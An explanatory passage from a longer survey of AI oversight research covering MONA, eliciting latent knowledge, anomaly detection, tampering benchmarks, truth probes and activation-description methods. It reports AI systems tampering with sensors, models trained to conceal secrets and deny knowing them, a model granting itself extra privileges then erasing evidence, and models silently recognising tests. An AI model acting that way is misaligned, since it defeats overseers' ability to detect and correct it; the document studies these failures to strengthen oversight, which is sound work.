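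This protection depends on how the designers divide the task into steps. If they treat the whole routine as one step, the low reading counts as immediate reward, and MONA is no different from ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA could not have kept Thompson's search from using strange physical effects, since each of his circuits got a single score. In the programming experiment, a model could cheat in one step by writing code that listed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage on its own. They say this may be a severe restriction for a very capable agent.

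Other harmful steps look ordinary. In 2011, before researchers described Rowhammer, an overseer might have had to approve the order in which a program reads its data. If 100 orders looked equally efficient, the overseer would approve them all equally, even if one of them flipped a bit that would raise the program's score much later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would move towards the harmful order once the agent had tried it a few times. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer that order, but the agent might still choose it by chance about once in 100 times.

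An agent that wanted to flip the bit for some other reason could choose that order every time and receive full approval. MONA removes an incentive created by training but not the goals a model already has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue hacks that its training never directly encouraged.

The overseer's missing knowledge can also make a harmful step look better than the alternatives. Neither MONA nor quantilization protects people from mistakes they would make themselves. If the robot shuts the windows to keep dust out, an overseer who doesn't know that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide may approve, and MONA would then train the robot to do it. A quantilizer based on human cleaners would not help much, because many of them would shut the windows too.

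### The cost of staying understandable

Both methods also suppress good ideas. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model imitating a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If a breakthrough appears in one base plan in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will produce it at most once in 10 million attempts. To make the breakthrough likely, designers would have to reduce *q* to about one in a billion, and the guarantee would not protect against any harm at least as common as the breakthrough.

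Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a limitation of MONA with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have had great difficulty teaching it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the score may be wrong, an overseer who can't tell a brilliant plan from an exploit has a reason to reject both.

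In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Since then, agents being tested have broken into other organisations' systems. This strengthens the case for accepting some loss of performance, at least when training agents that can reach real networks.

The loss need not be permanent, because overseers can learn. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts got better at finding its moves, and overseers with similar training could approve plans they would once have rejected as blunders. But if overseers learn which strange plans to trust only by seeing which ones scored well, their approval will depend on outcomes again, and they may learn to approve an exploit without understanding it.

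## Can a model be made to report what it knows and people do not?

An overseer who rejects every plan that nobody understands will lose some good ones, and may still approve a harmful step that looks ordinary. It would help if the overseer could question the agent and get truthful answers. If the cleaning robot tracks humidity internally, for example, its designers could ask whether the floor is cleaner or the air is just drier. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, called the problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge". Researchers have since run many experiments on it, mostly using facts they had hidden in the model themselves.

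### A diamond, a vault and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI has a predictor, which takes the current camera picture and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many series of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

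People have to judge by the video because many of the plans are too complicated to follow. But the video looks the same whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, swaps it for a convincing fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera. Extra cameras would make cheating harder, but a good enough search might find a plan that fools them all.

But the predictor seems to know about the tampering, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. Christiano and colleagues look for signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the predictor's internal computation that reliably tracks where the diamond is and helps it predict the video. They don't define knowledge formally.

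Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still in the room, people can reject the plan without an explanation of how the theft works. They call this narrow elicitation, and it makes facts unknown to humans much less of an obstacle than they first appear. An AI might exploit physics that would take people years to learn, but a child could still understand the question about the diamond.

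### Two reporters that pass the same test

Designers could train the reporter on simple cases, where people can see what happened and are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two quite different reporters that this training might produce.

The **direct translator** looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator checks which points contain diamond and answers accordingly. The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video and infers what a person would conclude from them, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

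Both reporters give the same answers in every case that people understand, so both get a perfect score in training. They disagree only when people are wrong, which is when the designers need the reporter most. If training produces the human simulator, the search will favour plans that fool people, just as it did without a reporter.

The human simulator has learned to give the answer a person would give, and its training data never distinguished that from reporting what happened, so it isn't lying in any ordinary sense.

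### Fifty wrong labels

The direct translator can score worse than the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 training cases, and 50 of them contain tampering that no labeller can detect. The labellers wrongly write "the diamond is safe" for those 50.

| Reporter | Cases where it contradicts the label | Cases where it is wrong about the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 50 | 0 |
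| Human simulator | 0 | 50 |

This assumes that the predictor is right about all 10,000 cases. Training uses only the labels, so where a label is wrong, it counts the truthful reporter's correct answer as an error and favours the human simulator.

The size of this advantage depends on how training scores the answers. Suppose each reporter gives 99% probability to its own answer, and the penalty is the usual −log₂ of the probability it gives to the label. Contradicting a label then adds about 6.6 bits of penalty, while agreeing adds almost nothing. If the direct translator contradicts 50 labels, it falls behind by about 330 bits. Designers could offset this by also penalizing complexity, but if training weighs a bit of complexity equally with a bit of error, the human simulator would have to take at least 330 more bits to describe than the direct translator. Collecting more data of the same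 quality widens the gap, to about 3,300 bits with 100,000 cases.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce such errors. Designers could penalize an answer only if people are confident that another answer is better. They could train a critic to point out how the labellers might be wrong, or recheck any case with an unusually large influence on the reporter. If training needs 10,000 cases, they estimate that it can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. The error rate in the example is 50 times that.

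They also propose collecting the training cases from a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering would be obvious. This should help, but a weak AI can still stumble on an effect that nobody knows about, as the Q\*bert player did. Labellers who don't know about the effect will also be confident in their wrong answers, so asking them to skip cases they feel unsure of won't remove those answers.

### Proposed remedies and how they might fail

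ARC studies the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a human simulator or something equally bad. The outcome of several rounds depends on whether the missing fact is one that people overlooked or one that no human knows.

#### Let a person do the tampering

A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer who happens to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would disagree with the operator's label and lose points.

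The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideally careful person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would answer all of these training questions correctly, but it would still fail if the AI later exploited something that isn't on any person's list. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a property of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, through physics that people don't understand. Rowhammer was like this until people discovered it. The remedy therefore works for facts that people overlook but not for facts that no human knows.

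#### Let AI systems teach people first

AI assistants could do research and explain the results, so that the labellers know as much as the AI that guards the vault. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest, but object that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than finding an explanation that people can follow. For example, a future system might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the resources needed by one that must also produce an explanation. If so, the assistants will fall behind the vault AI, and the reporter can imitate a very well-informed person and still miss whatever the assistants have not yet explained.

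*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a more recent proposal, faces a similar difficulty. The idea is to train a model under overseers of varying quality, tell it how good each overseer is, and later ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. The model might then report the truth, or it might answer as it would for a very careful human, since both fit the training data.

#### Reward reporters that do less work

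To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work through everything a person might infer from the video, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computation might therefore favour the direct translator.

This fails if translation also takes a lot of computation. Answering a question about one diamond may require combining a great many of a predictor's 10¹³ variables, while the computation needed to imitate a person stays the same however large the predictor is. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones, because real inference problems can be very hard and a clever choice of training cases might give the direct translator a lasting advantage. They also suggest comparing answers across many similar situations. If a reporter's answers mention tampering whenever it is visible, but never in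 nearly identical situations where it is hidden, the designers have reason to suspect that the reporter is a human simulator.

A counterexample in this game only has to be possible. It shows that a training method is not guaranteed to work, but an ordinary network trained in the ordinary way might still report truthfully. ARC focuses on the worst case because a method that works on today's models could stop working on more capable ones with little warning. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

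### When the model has no word for "diamond"

All this assumes that the reporter can find the diamond in the predictor's model of the world. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. People think in terms of solid objects that persist over time, but a predictor might track fields and particles instead, or use patterns that no person would recognise as concepts. Christiano and colleagues worry most about such messy mismatches, and point out that researchers can recognise only some of what goes on inside language models.

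A question can have a clear answer even when the predictor lacks the concepts it uses. Suppose a predictor has no concept of a chair, and someone asks whether this is the same chair that was here a minute ago. If nobody touched it, the answer should be "yes", since the room looks the same because the chair stayed put. If somebody replaced it with a copy, saying that nothing had happened would be plainly wrong, even if the replacement relied on principles unknown to people. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that reported only that something outside human understanding had happened.

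Narrow elicitation requires only that the designers' own concepts correspond to something in the model. It doesn't require people to learn an unfamiliar concept, though the grandmasters who learned some of AlphaZero's ideas show that this is sometimes possible.

That leaves two gaps. First, if an AI has an effect that people have no concept for, nobody will know to ask about it. Christiano and colleagues accept this because asking whether people are alive and well may be enough to keep them safe while they learn more. Second, if a system exploits an effect without representing it, as Layzell's radios did, it contains no knowledge of that effect for a reporter to translate.

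### Good results for unusual reasons

In 2022 Christiano proposed an approach that might not need a translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault, but asks whether the predictor expects to see a diamond for the usual reason. Designers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Collect cases in which they are confident that nobody tampered with the camera.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computation, of why the predicted video shows a diamond in those cases.
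3. For each new plan, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, reject the plan or investigate.

The explanation could be a mathematical object too large for anyone to read. The designers also don't need to know what tampering looks like, so in principle the method would work on an exploit that relies on a fact no human knows.

The main difficulty is defining precisely what counts as an explanation. ARC proposes assuming that two things are independent unless an argument connects them. Suppose each of three cameras has a 1% chance of showing a diamond in an empty vault because of a fault. If the faults are independent, all three cameras will be wrong together about once in a million times, so a confident prediction that all three will show a diamond needs an explanation. Normally the explanation is that the diamond is there. If the part of the predictor's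 computation that represents the diamond's presence doesn't account for the agreement in a new case, something else must be making the cameras agree.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed a paper on making this kind of reasoning precise. The paper formulates the problem, in the hope that a solution will let researchers define an anomaly mathematically. David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, later published a series of essays on the difficulties, including *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), which concerns estimating the probability of events too rare to show up in tests. ARC's approach was thus still a research programme with basic parts missing, and the detectors that other groups have tested rely on statistics instead of formal explanations.

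#### Alice, Bob and simple detectors

EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a test that the research group built in 2023. The group trained language models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A detector that has seen only normal behaviour must then flag when the model switches to the other way of answering. In the 2024 version of the original paper, one detector did this with an AUC of 0.95.

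Later tests were less encouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tried many kinds of detector on similar models. Some distinguished the two behaviours very well on some tasks, but none was reliable across all models and tasks. The paper concludes that such methods may already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but need to improve before they are used in high-stakes settings.

That paper also proposes using detectors to find suspicious training data, which would help with the 50 wrong labels. Suppose a detector flags all 50 and 1% of the 9,950 normal cases, or about 150 cases in total. The labellers still couldn't tell which ones involved tampering, but they could discard all 150 and lose very little. The direct translator would then be level with the human simulator instead of 330 bits behind.

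The same detector would be much less convenient on a working vault. If one plan in 10,000 involves tampering, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. If the tampering relies on something people don't know, they can't tell whether an alarm is false by looking more closely at the plan, so they would have to give up about 1% of their good plans.

#### Tests of measurement tampering

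*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains four text datasets that imitate the vault more closely, one of them a simplified version of the diamond story. Each example comes with several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred, and a language model learns to predict them. The researchers also supply a trusted set of examples with no tampering. Among the remaining examples in which every measurement is positive, the task is to separate those where the outcome really occurred from those where something interfered with the measurements.

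Their methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the four collections but fell short of the best possible performance. The design is realistic in an important way, because the detector never gets a labelled example of hard-to-see tampering. But the researchers put the tampering into the data themselves, so they knew what kinds the detectors had to find.

### Looking for truth inside a language model

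Another line of work looks directly at a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text. The best-known early method comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It needs no human answers. The researchers took a yes-or-no question, added "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and recorded the activations for both. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives *p* to the "yes" copy and *q* to the "no" copy, training minimizes

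(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half. Across six models and ten question datasets, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

The method's weakness is that truth isn't the only property with this structure. For any property that a question either has or lacks, a probe that outputs *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent, makes the whole expression zero. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They also found that when they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the probe tended to recover Alice's opinion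 instead of the right answer. What a typical person would believe is consistent in the same way, so the method gives no general reason to expect a direct translator instead of a human simulator.

Probes trained on known answers have done better. In EleutherAI's models, a probe could often recover the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The 2024 paper reports that the best method closed 89% of the gap in AUC between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the questions were harder than any the probe had trained on. The 75% matters more because eliciting latent knowledge depends on generalizing from easy questions to hard ones. But people still knew the answers to the hard questions, and training a model to follow a simple rule for Bob does not push it to hide or distort its representation of the truth.

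### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They built three kinds:

- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. It learned from 300 conversations, none of which contained the word.
- **A coded instruction.** The model obeys an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and never reveals what the instruction says.
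- **The user's gender.** The model gives advice that suits either a man or a woman, and says that it has no information about the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret, with and without help from various techniques. For the coded instruction and the user's gender, the best techniques were to begin the audited model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, or to have it write the user's side of the conversation. Neither required access to activations, and with this help the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time.

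Methods that read activations also helped in those two settings, but less. No method worked well when the auditor asked directly for the secret word. The researchers think a model can refuse such a question without recalling the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. An auditor therefore has to read the activations while the model is using the knowledge.

An earlier version of the experiment made reading activations look much more effective. The researchers had trained two of the model types almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left an artificial trace of it throughout their activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage shrank. A secret planted to test a method may therefore be unusually easy to find.

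The success of such simple prompts is useful for auditors but is little evidence that prompting would work in the vault case. These models have learned not to say something they could easily put into words. A predictor that has never learned to describe its knowledge has no withheld answer for a prompt to draw out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to address this by training a second persona inside the same model, with access to its internal states, to report what the main persona leaves out.

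### Translating activations into English

The most ambitious recent methods train one language model to describe another's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and Chua (2025) train a model, the oracle, to answer questions about activations given to it as input. The oracle could recover facts and harmful tendencies that a model had acquired through further training, even though they did not appear in the text that model was reading. The oracle had never trained on activations from a model modified in this way.

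An oracle needs training questions with known answers. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation *h* into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *ĥ*. Both learn to reduce the average of |*h* − *ĥ*|². The researchers measure success by

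fraction explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − mean of *h*|²)

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a guess of the same average activation every time. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers start from models that have learned to summarize text, and penalize them for drifting too far from that starting point. The descriptions remain readable but include false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text doesn't mention. Themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more reliable than single details.

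Some of the descriptions have led to findings that people could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

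The researchers also tested whether a description mattered to the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description showed it planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

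Auditors have since used the method on more worrying behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations characterized the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. People would want this kind of report from an agent using a channel they had not planned for.

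### How much do the descriptions add?

Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on facts that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, seems to pick up from a text but can't state reliably. They used three collections of writing:

| Hidden fact | Number of texts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a blog's author | 901 | Three age groups |
| Period of a book | 996 | Three periods between 1700 and 1920 |
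| Native language of an essay's writer | 849 | Nine languages |

They removed texts that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen the question in 32 wordings, once with the text and once with descriptions of its activations at a few points in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

This is good evidence that a model can use information it doesn't report when asked. However, the information was available to other readers, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when given only the text.

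Another test measured whether descriptions of Qwen's activations could reveal why it had made a mistake. The researchers showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chose the marked answer, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had misled it. They collected 438 cases in which it had, and 438 in which Qwen gave the same wrong answer without the mark. A judge then used a description of Qwen's activations to tell the two kinds of case apart. The judge's performance improved early in the method's training, but did not improve with further training or with the changes that helped on most other tests. One explanation is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in a different situation.

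Improving the descriptions also brings back, on a small scale, the problem of the two reporters. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false statements by having a judge reward claims it could verify against the text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they limited it to a short final stage. The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state and was instructed to ignore them. Such training can make a description more accurate about the text without making it more truthful about what the model knows, which people can't see for themselves.

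A describing model could also reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and draw its own conclusions, rather than reporting the other model's. This effect is called text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says it makes such systems hard to evaluate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that existing tests can be solved from the conversation alone and that the describing model often reports its own knowledge instead of the other model's.

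Models with secret words provide a partial answer, since the word doesn't appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested descriptions on twelve such models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" or "snow". The describing models had been trained only on the original versions, without the secrets, yet their descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models tested. Hints in a conversation can still give a word away, so these results don't completely rule out text inversion.

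Training an activation oracle further on a concept can also make it worse at detecting that concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that this could happen to oracles trained further on activations from secret-word models. If such an oracle flagged nothing, an auditor might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find.

### Do these experiments test the hard case?

Researchers can grade a reporter's answers only if they know the correct ones. Cywiński and colleagues chose the secrets themselves, and the blogs in Bazzani and Mossing's test came with their writers' ages. *MechELK* (2026) claims to find latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's own answer is wrong or evasive, and its researchers needed the correct answers to calculate that figure. These experiments can show that a method recovers information a model withholds or fails to mention, but they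 can't directly show that it would recover a fact nobody knows.

Planted secrets are also easy cases because a word like "moon" has a clear meaning that both the model and the reader already know. A regularity unknown to humans may have no name, and a method that describes activations in English might miss it or replace it with the nearest familiar idea. Anthropic's published descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained. Nobody knows how much of that is noise and how much is information that the describing model could not put into words.

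Still, experimenters don't have to understand an exploit to grade answers about its result. In the vault, a person could open the door and look for the diamond without knowing how the theft worked. A harder test could therefore use an exploit that an optimizer had found and nobody could explain, and a separate measurement to establish what happened. The experimenters would train the reporter only on labels from people who had not seen that measurement. Its answers would then match the measurement if it were a direct translator, and those people's judgments if it were a human simulator.

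The retinal photographs could provide a simpler test, because each patient's sex was on record even though eye doctors couldn't see it in the images. Researchers could train a reporter on questions that eye doctors can answer, then ask it for each patient's sex and compare its answers with the records. None of the experiments above has quite this design. Roger and colleagues came close by withholding the labels for tampering, but they had chosen the tampering themselves.

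Real audits come closer in one respect, because the investigators start without the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to look for cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They could not check those beliefs directly, but they showed that descriptions of this belief appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but it depends on the researchers knowing which situations ought to produce the belief. They would have no such expectation for a fact that no human knows.

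The faulty translations are the best example here of a method revealing something people did not know. Somebody could have found them by reading the training data, so they count as an oversight rather than a fact unknown to humans. The researchers could also confirm the finding by looking at the data. If a description pointed to an unknown property of a memory chip, they would have to build an experiment to check whether it was real. Because the descriptions often contain false details, many of those experiments would find nothing.
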